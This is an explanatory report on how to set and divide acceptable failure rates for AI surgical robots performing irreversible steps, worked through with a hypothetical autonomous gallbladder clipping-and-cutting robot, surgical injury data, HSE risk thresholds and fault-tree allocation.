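# Setting Acceptable Error Budgets for AI in Irreversible Physical Procedures

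## What an error budget is and why irreversible procedures need a different one

An error budget is the number or rate of failures that a system may have over a stated amount of use. The term comes from software operations, the work of running websites and other online services, where a failure is usually a page that does not load. A medical machine that uses artificial intelligence (AI) to cut tissue, fire a laser or deliver a dose will also sometimes make mistakes, and some of them will be irreversible, meaning that nobody can restore the patient to the earlier state. Somebody therefore has to decide how often such a machine may fail, and somebody, usually a regulator, has to judge whether it stays within that limit. Testing can demonstrate failure rates only down to a certain level, and patients may need a lower rate. The central difficulty is deciding what a certifier should do in that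 case.

### How software teams use the budget

The standard account of error budgets is Google's *Embracing Risk*, a chapter on how the company manages the reliability of its services. Product managers set a target, called the service level objective, such as answering 99.999% of requests correctly over a quarter. The remaining 0.001% is the error budget. A monitoring system counts the failures, and a fault that causes 0.0002% of the quarter's requests to fail uses 20% of the budget. While some budget remains, developers may keep releasing new versions. When it runs out, releases stop and engineers work on testing and repair. Some teams slow releases down or undo recent ones as the budget runs low.

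Teams using this scheme do not aim for 100% reliability. Google's engineers found that one improvement in reliability may cost 100 times as much as the one before, and that users on an unreliable phone connection cannot notice the difference. In their example, raising reliability from 99.9% to 99.99% is worth $900 to a service that earns $1 million, so the company should pay for the improvement only if it costs less than that. Teams also try not to exceed the target by a wide margin, because they could have used the unspent budget to add features.

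### What changes when the harm is permanent

Error budgets work for software because most software failures do little harm, are quick to spot and are easy to reverse. Often the user only has to reload the page. TechBeacon, a trade site for software teams, advises releasing changes gradually so that a team can roll back a bad one before it uses up the budget.

To remove a gallbladder, a surgeon has to cut the cystic duct, a short tube that joins the gallbladder to the main bile duct, which carries bile from the liver to the gut. Cutting the main duct by mistake is one of the most serious things that can go wrong. If a robot's software made this mistake, withdrawing the software would protect only later patients, and the hospital might not know to do it right away. A monitoring system detects a failed web request within seconds, whereas a duct injury can go unnoticed until the patient falls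 ill days later, and by then the same software may have operated on many other people.

Irreversible procedures also involve far smaller numbers. Google's chapter describes a service that handles 2.5 million requests a day with a target of 99.99%. It can fail 250 times a day and stay within budget, so its engineers can track failures against the budget as they happen. A hospital whose robot removes 200 gallbladders a year, under a limit of 1 duct injury per 1,000 operations, has an annual budget of 0.2 injuries. A single injury uses up five years' budget. In most years the hospital will see none, and it may well see none in a given year even if the robot's true rate is three times the limit. The hospital cannot learn the failure rate by counting injuries as they happen, so most of the evidence has to exist before the robot operates on its first patient.

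The two budgets also differ morally, because the company in the $900 calculation both saves the money and bears the loss, whereas in surgery the patient bears the injury and the savings go largely to others. A budget for irreversible harm can only be an upper limit. No hospital would defend using a riskier version of its software by saying that that year's injuries were below the limit.

Google's engineers describe a mild form of this problem. They contrast an address book that fails to show profile pictures with one that shows a user's private contacts to a stranger. They think it appropriate to take the whole service down while they investigate the leak, however much error budget is left. The leak can't be undone once the stranger has seen the contacts. They also note that in safety-critical systems, the tolerance for risk is usually part of the product's basic definition. A surgical robot's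 limit has to be set in roughly the same way.

### Failure, harm and the units of a rate

A failure is a departure from the required behaviour. Testers have to define it before the test begins, or they will be tempted to reclassify awkward results afterwards. Harm is the injury or damage that a failure causes, and many failures cause none. If a robot clips the wrong tube and the surgeon removes the clip in time, the robot has failed but the patient is unhurt. Safety engineers call this a near miss. If the clipped tube is cut, the patient is harmed. Near misses are usually much more common than injuries, so testers can collect more data on them. But they are a poor guide to the injury rate unless testers know what fraction would turn into injuries, and that fraction can change with the surgeon, the patient or the software version.

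Error rates come in different units, and confusing them can make a system look much safer or more dangerous than it is. A patient about to have an operation wants to know the rate per procedure. A rate per hour suits equipment that runs continuously, such as an infusion pump, because exposure grows with time. A rate per demand suits a safeguard that is used only when needed, such as an emergency stop. Converting one rate into another requires more information, such as how often the safeguard is needed. If an emergency stop fails on 1 demand in 100, and the robot needs stopping in 1 operation in 20, the stop fails when needed in 1 operation in 2,000.

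A test covers only a sample of a robot's operations, so a robot with a true failure rate of 1 in 50 can easily complete ten operations without a fault. Testers therefore report an upper confidence bound, the highest failure rate still compatible with the results at a stated confidence level, usually 95%. If testers computed such bounds for a great many systems, at least 95% of the bounds would be at or above their systems' true failure rates. The confidence level does not mean that 95% of patients are safe, or that this particular robot has a 95% chance of meeting its limit.

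### What surgical machines do now

Researchers often describe autonomy in surgery on a six-level scale adapted from the one for self-driving cars. According to *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Gastric Cancer Surgery*, the scale runs from level 0, fully manual control, to level 5, complete autonomy. At level 1, the machine steadies or restrains the surgeon's hand. At level 2, it carries out one task that the surgeon sets up and starts. At level 3, it proposes a plan and executes it once the surgeon approves. At level 4, it makes its own decisions during the operation while a surgeon watches.

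Most surgical robots on the market are at level 0, according to *Artificial Intelligence in Minimally Invasive and Robotic Gastrointestinal Surgery*, a review from January 2026. The word "robot" is a little misleading, because with the da Vinci, the best-known system, a surgeon moves every instrument from a console. *Surgical robots are gaining autonomy, but surgeons still run the operating room* (Nordqvist, 2026) confirmed in September that this is still the case in hospitals.

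Some automated surgical steps are routine. In laser eye surgery, a computer steers the pulses across the cornea in a pattern chosen by the surgeon, and some orthopaedic robots mill bone along a path the surgeon has planned from a scan. In both cases the plan exists before the first cut, and the target either holds still or is easy to track. Soft tissue stretches and slides as soon as an instrument touches it, so the machine has to sense these changes and adjust during the procedure.

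Autonomous surgery has made some progress in experiments on live animals. In 2016, EE World carried the announcement that a team at Children's National in Washington had performed the first supervised autonomous soft-tissue surgery on a live subject. In August 2025, the Chinese University of Hong Kong announced that its system had held back tissue, picked up gauze and clipped a blood vessel in a live animal without a human operating the controls (CUHK, 2025). Quast's *No Hands on Deck* describes reports that a robot from the Shanghai company MedBot removed a live pig's gallbladder by itself in December 2025, although the company had published no peer-reviewed paper on it. The robot reportedly completed 88% of the steps at the first attempt and adjusted itself to finish the rest. That figure gives little information about injuries unless we know which steps made up the other 12%, because a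 robot can retry a missed grasp but can't undo a wrong cut.

One case reported in 2026 does not belong on this list because it was level 0. In a paper that *Nature* published in July, a team at the University of California San Diego described using humanoid robots to remove gallbladders from live animals. Surgeons controlled the robots remotely, according to UC San Diego's *Surgeons Use Teleoperated Humanoid Robots to Perform Live Surgery*.

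Partial autonomy has been tested in human eye surgery. Krader's *A New Era in Cataract Surgery* reports that the surgeon Uday Devgan carried out ten cataract operations in October 2025 with Polaris, an investigational robot from Horizon Surgical Systems. Devgan controlled the robot throughout five of them. In the other five, he controlled it for part of the operation and only supervised for the rest. The design resembles level 3 because Polaris proposes a path for the instrument, the surgeon validates it, and the robot then follows it autonomously, according to ESCRS, the European society of cataract surgeons. UCLA Samueli's *UCLA Research Leads to World’s First Robotic-Assisted Cataract Surgery* reports that Horizon announced no adverse events among the ten patients. These operations show that the procedure is feasible, but ten patients are far too few to estimate how often it would go wrong.

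### The SRT-H experiment

*SRT-H* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Johns Hopkins, Stanford and the company Optosurgical, describes the best-documented attempt at an autonomous soft-tissue procedure with irreversible steps. A da Vinci robot clipped and cut the cystic duct and the cystic artery, which supplies the gallbladder, in eight pig gallbladders outside the body. The robot had not encountered these organs in training, and it completed all eight procedures without human intervention.

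*ImitateCholec* (Hansen, Kim and colleagues, 2026) divides the procedure into 17 steps. The robot first grasps the neck of the gallbladder. On the left tube, it places one clip at the bottom, a second close to it and a third at the top, returning to its starting position after each. It then cuts the tube and returns again. It repeats these eight steps on the right tube. Of the 17 steps, six place clips, eight are return movements and only two are cuts.

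The robot learned by imitating about 18,000 demonstrations, which people recorded by operating it on 34 other pig gallbladders. Some demonstrations deliberately began with an error, such as a misaligned clip applier, and then showed the correction. Two neural networks control the robot. *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*, DeepLearning.AI's summary of the research, explains that every three seconds the higher-level network uses the five latest camera frames to produce an instruction in words, which is either the next step or, if the network detects an error, a correction such as "move right arm to the right". The lower-level network turns the instruction into about two seconds of movement.

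Videos on the *SRT-H* project page show the gripper missing the gallbladder, the clip applier overshooting its target, and the clip applier reaching for both tubes at once. Each time, the higher-level network redirected the arm. Whether the third case counts as a near miss depends on how the testers defined failure. The network chose the right correction, from 18 possible kinds of movement, only 70% of the time, but the operations still succeeded, presumably because another correction could follow three seconds later. The researchers say they would rather build a robot that recovers from small mistakes than try to eliminate every one. This applies the software team's method of detecting and rolling back errors within a single operation, and it suits 15 of the 17 steps fairly well. A badly placed clip may be removable, though it can damage the tube. But the method can't undo a cut through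 the wrong duct.

The experiment also left out much of what makes the operation dangerous. Axel Krieger, who leads the Johns Hopkins group, told Science Friday's *A Robot Performed Surgery All By Itself* (2025) that gallbladder removal has three main parts: dissection, clipping and cutting, and removal. The robot did only the clipping and cutting. It worked on organs outside the body, which do not bleed or move with breathing, and the researchers' test with red dye changed only how the scene looked. People reloaded the clips and swapped the tools. In a small comparison with one surgeon, the robot was about 41% slower, partly, Krieger said, because the team ran it slowly so that they could step in.

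In the study by Hansen and colleagues, people prepared the training organs by dissecting the tissue until both tubes were clearly visible. They also excluded about 10% of organs for abnormal anatomy, such as an artery crossing the duct. The robot therefore learns to clip and cut a "left tube" and a "right tube", typically the duct and the artery, that somebody has already exposed. Surgeons injure the main bile duct mostly by mistaking it for the cystic duct, and that mistake tends to begin during the dissection, which the robot's training leaves out.

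*SurgVIL* (2026), which tested a later system, suggests how much the choice of organs can matter. One learned policy completed a gallbladder task in 17 of 20 trials on an artificial model, 14 of 20 on normal tissue outside the body and 10 of 20 on abnormal tissue. The remaining trials were failures to complete the task, so they do not give an injury rate. But the differences show that a failure rate means little without its operating conditions, meaning the patients, settings, equipment and users it is claimed to cover. Even for organs like the eight in the SRT-H experiment, a perfect score is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate of up to about 31%.

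### A robot with a limit of 1 in 1,000

The running example is a hypothetical successor to SRT-H that works on living patients. A surgeon dissects the tissue and exposes the two tubes. The robot then clips and cuts them while the surgeon watches and can stop it at any moment. The surgeon finishes the operation. The assumed limit is 1 serious bile duct injury per 1,000 procedures. No regulator has set this figure, which is used here because it makes the arithmetic easy.

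The limit applies to the share of procedures that cause harm. It covers the robot and the supervising surgeon together, so an injury counts even if a more alert surgeon would have pressed the stop button in time. A clip placed on the wrong tube and removed by the surgeon without damage is worth recording, but it does not count towards the 1 in 1,000.

The limit requires 99.9% of operations to be free of serious duct injury. Google gives the same percentage as a typical quarterly target for its office software. Surgeons in the United States remove more than 750,000 gallbladders a year, according to Hansen and colleagues. If robots did the clipping and cutting in all of those operations and injured patients at exactly the limit, there would be at least 750 serious injuries a year.

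## Choosing the tolerable failure rate

Tests can measure how often a robot injures people, but somebody has to decide how many injuries are too many. Ideally they decide before testing starts, because otherwise a manufacturer can pick whatever limit its product meets. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes this order for AI systems in general, with a public authority setting the limit before engineers test against it. Whoever sets the limit has to name the harm, count the patients who will face it, choose a basis for the limit, and record who made the choice.

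### Naming the harm

Bile duct injuries vary widely in severity. *2020 WSES guidelines for the detection and management of bile duct injury* (de'Angelis, Catena and colleagues, 2021) describes minor injuries as burns or partial cuts that a surgeon can usually stitch and drain. In a typical major injury, the surgeon has clipped the main duct and cut through it. Another surgeon then has to join what remains to a loop of the small intestine. This restores the flow of bile but not the original duct, and a failed repair can leave the duct narrowed. Up to 3.5% of patients with a duct injury die. *Bile duct reconstruction following laparoscopic cholecystectomy in England* found that patients who needed the duct rebuilt were ten times as likely to die within a year as other gallbladder patients.

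The definition can change the rate more than tenfold. Swedish researchers who counted every bile leak as an injury found injuries in 1.5% of about 51,000 operations, but the English researchers put the rate of major injuries in that study at only 0.1%. The definition also has to describe what happens to the patient. Guzman, Marwaha and colleagues warn in a draft paper, *Regulating Digital Surgery to Balance Safety and Innovation*, that regulators often rely on technical benchmarks that may be poor indicators of patients' outcomes.

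For the gallbladder robot, a serious injury will mean one that leads surgeons to rebuild the bile duct within a year. Researchers have measured how often human surgeons cause such injuries, so we can compare the robot's rate with theirs. But this definition leaves out patients who die before surgeons can repair the duct.

### Counting the exposure

*The difficult laparoscopic cholecystectomy* (Abdallah, Sedky and Sedky, 2025) gives an estimate of 300,000 to 750,000 gallbladders removed by American surgeons each year, while *Outcome trends and safety measures after 30 years of laparoscopic cholecystectomy* (Pucher, Brunt and colleagues, 2018) puts the number at nearly 1 million. The table uses 700,000. Its last column assumes that 3.5% of serious injuries are fatal.

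| Serious injury rate | Injuries a year in 700,000 operations | Average time between injuries at a hospital doing 200 operations a year | One patient's risk of dying from a duct injury |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 in 1,000 | 2,100 | 20 months | 1 in 9,500 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 700 | 5 years | 1 in 29,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 7 | 500 years | 1 in 2.9 million |

A hospital that sees one injury in five years may regard it as bad luck, while a national regulator looking at the same rate sees 700 people a year who need major surgery because of a supposedly routine operation. Surgeons tend to take the hospital's view. According to Abdallah and colleagues, about 70% of them consider duct injuries unavoidable.

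### Matching human surgeons

Requiring the robot to do no worse than surgeons doesn't set a single limit, because surgeons' published rates of bile duct injury vary almost thirtyfold. *Risk factors and mitigating measures associated with bile duct injury during cholecystectomy* (Burns, Connor and colleagues, 2025) lists 31 studies. Among those with more than 30,000 patients, rates range from 0.09% to 2.57%. Part of the gap is due to differing definitions, since the study with the lowest rate counted only injuries that needed reconstruction.

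Injury rates also vary with the mix of patients. de’Angelis and colleagues put major injuries at 0.1% of planned operations and 0.3% of emergencies. *Patient Complexity and Bile Duct Injury After Robotic-Assisted vs Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy* (Mullens, Sheskey and colleagues, 2025) covered 737,908 hospital patients aged 66 or over in Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people, and divided them into three equal groups by risk of complications. In laparoscopic (keyhole) surgery, the average rate of injuries needing reconstruction was 0.23%, ranging from 0.15% in the lowest-risk group to 0.33% in the highest.

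When the surgeon operated through a level 0 robot, the injury rate averaged 0.72%, and it was 0.47% even among the lowest-risk patients. This finding is disputed. *Robotic Cholecystectomy* (Mukadam, Dang and colleagues, 2026) cites later studies in which experienced operators had rates of 0.0–0.1%, and a study of acute care in which both methods had a rate of about 0.38%. "As safe as a surgeon using a robot" could therefore mean about 7 injuries per 1,000 operations, or 1 or fewer.

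A fair comparison needs surgeons who treat the same kinds of patients as the robot. Burns and colleagues found that an acutely inflamed gallbladder raises the odds of injury by 74%. One study in their review linked unusual duct anatomy to odds about 17 times as high, but it had only 1,289 patients, so the estimate is very imprecise. The researchers who trained SRT-H left out organs with abnormal anatomy. If a hospital also excluded patients with abnormal anatomy from robotic surgery, its robot could match the average surgeon's injury rate and still do worse than surgeons do on easy cases. Correcting for this is hard because insurance records do not show how inflamed each gallbladder was, as *Comparative Safety of Robotic-Assisted vs Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy* (2023) acknowledges.

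Injury rates also vary between surgeons. In the English data, surgeons who had done more than 80 of these operations had 44% lower odds of causing an injury than those who had done fewer than 20. Pucher and colleagues cite insurance data in which less experienced surgeons had three times the injury rate of their seniors. Experience doesn't remove the risk, though, as about a third of injuries happen after a surgeon's 200th operation. A robot with exactly the average injury rate would put the better surgeons' patients at greater risk, even though it would protect the patients of weaker surgeons.

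Pucher and colleagues think many duct injuries almost certainly go unreported. They pooled 151 studies covering 505,292 patients, but 45 of the studies did not mention duct injuries. The overall rate is 0.32% if those 45 had none and 0.52% if they are left out. Because of underreporting, the true rate may be higher still. Investigators would watch a new robot closely and count most of its injuries, which could make it look worse than surgeons even if it were equally safe.

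Some patients can't get a surgeon in time. de’Angelis and colleagues recommend operating on an inflamed gallbladder within 48 hours, and no later than 10 days after symptoms begin, because delay lets the disease progress and makes complications more likely. For a patient facing a long wait, a robot somewhat worse than a good surgeon might still be safer. That argument does not apply to the robot in the running example, because it needs a surgeon in the room to expose the tubes and supervise.

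The assumed limit of 1 in 1,000 is about the rate that de'Angelis and colleagues give for planned operations, and a third of their rate for emergencies. To meet this limit, the robot would have to match surgeons on planned operations and do considerably better than them on the harder emergency cases.

### Setting an absolute ceiling

A regulator can also set a level of risk that nobody should have to bear, regardless of how often surgeons fail. The best-known figures come from the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace risks in Great Britain. In 1986 Sir Frank Layfield, who had led the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station, recommended that HSE publish guidelines on tolerable risk, based on public opinion.

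HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) divides risks into three regions. HSE normally regards risks in the top region as unacceptable whatever their benefits. This region begins at a 1 in 1,000 chance of death per year for workers, and at 1 in 10,000 for members of the public who have to bear a risk for the benefit of society as a whole. Below 1 in a million per year, the risk is broadly acceptable and HSE would not usually ask for more precautions. HSE calls the risks in between tolerable, and the people who create them must keep reducing them as far as is reasonably practicable. These figures are guidelines and apply only to deaths. In June 2025, HSE said it was moving the framework to new web pages and did not intend to change its principles.

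Most gallbladder patients have the operation once, so the risk per operation can be treated as the risk for that year. If the limit is 1 in 1,000, the risk of dying from a duct injury is 1 in 29,000, which falls in the tolerable region. At 3 in 1,000, the risk of death is slightly above HSE's ceiling for the public. For the risk to be broadly acceptable, the robot could cause no more than about 1 serious injury in 35,000 operations.

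HSE did not design these figures for patients, who accept the risk of surgery for their own benefit. Pucher and colleagues found that 0.08–0.14% of patients die after keyhole gallbladder removal, from all causes. That is about 1 in 1,000, so strictly applying the public ceiling would ban the operation. A ceiling on deaths also leaves out the great majority of injured patients, who survive.

HSE's rule for the tolerable region is more useful here. Its legal meaning comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a 1949 Court of Appeal judgment that HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* quotes. A mine owner had to weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it, and could refuse a precaution only if there was "a gross disproportion between them".

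Suppose an extra imaging check before each cut would reduce the robot's injury rate from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000 and cost $100 per operation. Over 700,000 operations, the check would cost $70 million and prevent 350 injuries, or $200,000 per injury prevented. If society valued preventing an injury at $150,000, the check would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test. HSE's rule would probably still require it, because $200,000 is not grossly more than $150,000. HSE's *HID's approach to ALARP decisions* notes that HSE's guidelines always require the disproportion to be gross but do not define "gross", so the exact threshold is unclear.

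Under this rule, a manufacturer whose robot's failure rate is already below the ceiling must still adopt every reasonable precaution, whereas a software team can spend whatever is left of its error budget.

HSE also expects employers to follow established good practice regardless of the estimated risk. A machine needs its guard even if someone uses it for only a minute. In gallbladder surgery, the nearest equivalent is the critical view of safety, which de'Angelis and colleagues strongly recommend. Before cutting, the surgeon clears the surrounding tissue, separates the lower part of the gallbladder from the liver, and checks that only two structures enter the gallbladder. Surgeons can get the complete view easily in only about half of operations. By HSE's reasoning, a low average injury rate would not justify letting a robot cut without that view.

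### Weighing benefit against harm

The limit could instead come from weighing the robot's expected benefits to patients against its expected harms. For example, in some of the studies that Mukadam and colleagues review, surgeons operating through a robot had to switch to open surgery in fewer than 1% of cases, compared with 2–3% for laparoscopic surgery. If this difference and the higher injury rate in the Medicare study were both real, robotic surgery would spare roughly 10 to 20 of every 1,000 patients an open operation but cause about 5 additional serious duct injuries. Anyone who considers a duct injury more than four times as bad as an open operation would then have to reject robotic surgery.

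This method counts benefits that a simple ceiling leaves out. HSE objects that the method sets no upper limit on risk, so a large enough benefit to most patients could justify almost any danger to a few.

Economists have also argued for extra caution with irreversible choices. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered whether to develop a piece of wild land. Waiting keeps the option to develop it later, whereas development can't be undone if the land turns out to have been worth more untouched. Waiting therefore has a value that a comparison of average costs and benefits leaves out. Claude Henry reached a similar conclusion in the same year and called it the irreversibility effect. Both results hold even for someone who isn't averse to risk, as long as they might learn more before they have to choose.

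To apply the argument to the robot with invented numbers, suppose there are 700,000 operations a year and surgeons seriously injure 3 patients per 1,000. The robot is either good, with 0.5 injuries per 1,000, or bad, with 6, and experts think there is a 60% chance that it is good. Its expected rate is therefore 2.7 per 1,000, slightly better than the surgeons'. We can learn whether it is good or bad from a year of use or from a year-long study small enough to leave out of the totals.

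| Policy | Expected injuries, year 1 | Expected injuries, year 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study first, then release only a good robot | 2,100 | 1,050 | 3,150 |
| Release everywhere, withdraw a bad robot after a year | 1,890 | 1,050 | 2,940 |
| Release everywhere with no way of withdrawing it | 1,890 | 1,890 | 3,780 |

If nobody can withdraw the robot, studying it first prevents 630 injuries, as Arrow and Fisher's argument would suggest. If withdrawal is easy, immediate release results in 210 fewer injuries than studying it first. Their argument therefore depends on whether the *decision* to release the robot can be reversed. The permanence of each injury is a reason to count it as very severe, but it doesn't by itself make waiting better. Withdrawal could be difficult in practice, for example if surgeons had lost their skill at clipping and cutting while the robot did it for them.

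The answer also depends heavily on the experts' guess about whether the robot is good. If they put the chance at 50% instead of 60%, the study leads to 175 fewer expected injuries than immediate release, even when withdrawal is easy. Immediate release is also risky because a bad robot would injure 4,200 people in its first year, twice as many as the surgeons would.

The main reply to the argument for caution is that withholding a better treatment also does permanent harm. If the robot in the example is good, 1,750 people will suffer duct injuries during the year of study that the robot would have prevented. Their injuries are as severe as those a robot causes, but these people are much harder to identify because nobody can tell which of the surgeons' patients the robot would have spared. A certifier who counts only the injuries the robot causes will therefore wait too long to approve it.

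The history of gallbladder surgery offers evidence both for and against requiring a new technique to match the old failure rate. According to *The Revolution in Surgery That Saves Millions of Lives* (2026), surgeons injured the bile duct in fewer than 0.2% of open operations, but the rate rose to 0.5–1.5% when they took up keyhole surgery in the early 1990s. A regulator who insisted on matching the old rate would have blocked a technique that is now standard. But most of those surgeons had learned it on courses lasting one to three days and then practised unsupervised. A slower introduction might have secured the benefits with fewer injuries.

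### What people say they will accept

Patients' views ought to count because they bear the injuries. Several researchers have asked whether people want AI to make fewer mistakes than humans do, although none of the studies below concerned an irreversible procedure.

Lenskjold, Nybing and colleagues (2023), in *Should artificial intelligence have lower acceptable error rates than humans?*, polled staff at a morning meeting of a Copenhagen radiology department after the department's new AI system for diagnosing knee arthritis got its first patient wrong. They asked what error rate was acceptable for humans reading knee X-rays, and what rate was acceptable for AI. The 44 people in the analysis accepted an average of 11.3% from humans and 6.8% from AI. In earlier tests, the AI had an error rate of 13% and humans had 10–14%, so the staff wanted the AI to have about half the error rate that either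 had in those tests.

The poll was small and informal, and its participants included secretaries and administrators. Everyone answered the question about humans first, which may have influenced their second answer. The results exclude one person who would accept an 80% error rate from AI. More importantly, a misread knee X-ray is rarely dangerous, and a specialist later reread every image. Applying the ratio between the two averages to duct injuries would be a mistake.

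Other studies found similar attitudes. In *A survey of clinicians on the use of artificial intelligence in ophthalmology* (2021), which also covered dermatologists, radiologists and radiation oncologists, 64.1% of respondents said that AI used to screen for disease should outperform the average specialist, and 80.1% said the same of AI that helps specialists diagnose. The Swedish women interviewed for *Women’s perceptions and attitudes towards the use of AI in mammography* (2024) were much more willing to forgive a radiologist than an AI for missing a cancer. They felt that making mistakes is human, and most expected healthcare technology to make none.

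*The acceptability to patients with macular disease to have retreatment decisions* (2026) got a different result by asking people with an eye disease to rank whole packages of care, which differed in error rate, who made the decision and whether anyone checked it. The error rate and the presence of a checker mattered most. Whether a human or an AI decided mattered little, and participants hardly cared whether the checker was human. Perhaps people hold AI to a stricter standard when asked about it directly, but care mainly about accuracy when choosing between treatments. The second situation is closer to what a patient faces before an operation.

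Public opinion can also override the numbers. After four young people died on a canoeing trip in Lyme Bay in 1993, Britain introduced licences for companies that run adventure activities, even though deaths had been rare. HSE explains that society expects very high standards from organisations that look after young people. Patients under anaesthetic are at least as dependent on others, so a regulator could reasonably set the robot's limit below the surgeons' rate. However, a robot slightly safer than surgeons would then stay off the market, and some patients would suffer injuries it would have prevented.

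### One flaw in every robot

Two of the Swedish women gave a better reason for being stricter with AI. They pointed out that a radiologist who misses a few cancers in a day does limited damage, whereas an AI could make the same error systematically. Surgical robots that share software could do the same. At 700,000 operations a year, they would treat about 1,900 patients a day. If an update made them cut the wrong duct in 1 patient in 100, they would injure about 19 people a day. Surgeons recognise only about a quarter of duct injuries during the operation. If it took two weeks to notice the pattern and stop the robots, they would have injured about 270 people.

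An average rate can hide this danger. If 700,000 operations a year each carry an independent 1 in 1,000 risk of injury, the yearly total will be between about 650 and 750 injuries in roughly 19 years out of 20. Suppose instead that robots normally cause 350 injuries a year, half the limit, but about once every ten years a faulty update causes 3,500 more. Their long-run average is also 700 a year, but they would look twice as safe as required for most of a decade and injure 3,850 people in the year of the faulty update.

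Shared software also removes some of the protection that comes from differences among surgeons. A patient with unusual anatomy might do badly with one surgeon and well with another, but if every hospital runs the same program, that patient faces the same flaw everywhere. However, correcting the program can protect every later patient, whereas a surgeon who learns from a mistake mainly helps their own later patients.

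Human errors are not fully independent either. When surgeons switched to keyhole surgery, the new camera angle led many of them to mistake the main bile duct for the cystic duct, and injuries rose across whole regions. Software differs in degree, because it can spread a mistake overnight, while keyhole surgery took years to spread from one hospital to another.

For these reasons, a fleet of robots needs a second limit in addition to the limit on failures per operation. HSE sets a similar limit for major industrial sites, treating an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if it is likely to happen more than once in 5,000 years. For the fleet, the second limit could be the number of patients that a new software version may treat before doctors have had time to find injuries among the first patients.

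### Recording who decided

Each of these bases requires somebody's judgement to produce a number, so the record should show whose judgement it was. A manufacturer that chooses the limit alone has an interest in a lenient one. Surgeons know the operation best but may have come to regard injuries as normal. HSE consults employers, unions, professional bodies and advocacy groups before it proposes changes to the law, and in its 2001 document it promises to be open about the assumptions and uncertainties behind a decision. Some regulators already publish numerical limits, including one for emergency drug injectors and, in aviation, a limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours.

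A record for the gallbladder robot would define a serious injury as one that leads surgeons to rebuild the duct within a year. It would state the limit of 1 in 1,000, the types of patients it covers, the human injury rate used for comparison and the source of that rate. It would name the body that approved the limit, list the people it consulted and note any who disagreed. It would also set a review date, because the human rate can change. If surgeons reduced their rate to 1 in 2,000, a robot that only just met the old limit would cause serious injuries twice as often as they did.

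## Dividing the rate among steps, components and supervisors

The limit of 1 serious bile duct injury per 1,000 operations applies to the whole procedure, but no single team is responsible for all of it. One team writes the software that finds the duct, another builds the clip applier, and the hospital trains the surgeon who supervises. Each needs its own target, and together the targets must allow no more than 1 injury per 1,000 operations.

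### Building the fault tree

Engineers often work out these targets with a fault tree, which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also recommends for emergency drug injectors. As NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (Stamatelatos and Vesely, 2002) describes it, the analyst names one undesired event and looks for all the realistic ways it could happen, including hardware failures, software errors and human errors.

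The causes combine through gates. At an OR gate, any one cause is enough, so the probabilities of rare causes roughly add. At an AND gate, all the causes have to occur together. Their probabilities multiply only if the causes are independent, meaning that one does not make another more likely.

For the gallbladder robot, the undesired event is a serious duct injury, and three kinds of robot error could cause it. The robot could misidentify the anatomy and cut the main duct. It could choose the correct tube but move an instrument wrongly and tear the main duct. Or it could place a clip so badly that it also pinches the main duct. Each error causes an injury only if the surgeon detects it too late or not at all. In the fault tree, each error joins late or missed detection at an AND gate, and the outputs of the three AND gates feed an OR gate. The figures below are invented.

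| Robot error | Errors per 1,000 operations | Share detected too late | Injuries per 1,000 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misidentified anatomy | 7 | 1 in 10 | 0.7 |
| Wrong instrument motion | 0.2 | 1 in 2 | 0.1 |
| Badly placed clip | 2 | 1 in 20 | 0.1 |
| Reserve for causes missing from the tree | | | 0.1 |
| Total | | | 1.0 |

The surgeon catches a badly placed clip more often than a wrong movement because the clip stays in view, while the movement may be over in a second. Simple addition overstates the total here by less than 1 injury per million operations, because it counts an operation with two errors twice.

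Misidentification gets most of the budget because it is how surgeons usually injure ducts. *Artificial Intelligence for Automated Recognition of Hepatocystic Anatomy During Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy* (Cosma, Molnar and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of 252 injuries that identified a visual illusion as the primary cause of 97%. Engineers shouldn't simply copy that percentage, because a robot may make mistakes that surgeons rarely make, such as misjudging depth. They also have to consider which parts they can improve. Halving the misidentification rate would free 0.35 injuries per 1,000 to allocate elsewhere, compared with only 0.05 from halving the rate of wrong movements.

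The table also shows how much the design depends on the surgeon. If nobody caught the robot's errors and every one led to an injury, the total would be 9.3 per 1,000, more than nine times the limit.

### Adding up the steps

If each of *n* steps fails independently with probability *p*, the chance that at least one fails is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* (Butler and Finelli, 1991) uses this formula for programs that process a long series of inputs. The clipping and cutting procedure has 17 steps. If each fails 1 time in 1,000, at least one will fail in about 1.7% of procedures, or 1 in 59.

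Dividing the total of 1 in 1,000 equally among the 17 steps would allow each step to fail only once in 17,000 procedures. Equal shares would waste effort, though, since eight of the steps just return the instrument to its starting position. If only the two cuts could cause injuries, each cut could fail once in 2,000 procedures.

The formula also applies to the robot's decisions. SRT-H's higher-level network issues an instruction every three seconds, so a robot that worked this way for five minutes would issue 100. If any wrong instruction could cause an injury, the error rate per instruction could be no more than about 1 in 100,000. SRT-H could recover from many wrong instructions, so the real requirement would be looser.

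These totals assume that failures are independent. If every step failed in the same few patients, only 0.1% of procedures would have a failure, although those procedures would go very badly. Shared causes therefore reduce the total at an OR gate but increase it at an AND gate. The increase matters more here because the safeguards are at the AND gates.

### Checking before each cut

A check is most useful immediately before an irreversible step. The gallbladder robot should check the anatomy before it places the first clip on each tube, and again before each cut. It could look for the critical view of safety, in which only two structures enter the gallbladder. If the check stopped 9 out of 10 misidentifications and failed independently of the surgeon, injuries from this cause would fall from 0.7 to 0.07 per 1,000.

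Software for this purpose exists, but its benefit to patients is unproven. Cosma and colleagues examined 39 reports on programs that recognise the anatomy or assess the view. In 24 of them, researchers had tested the program only offline or on data from the same source as its training data. Six described trials during real operations. None showed a reduction in duct injuries, but these injuries are so rare that even a good program's benefit would be hard to show.

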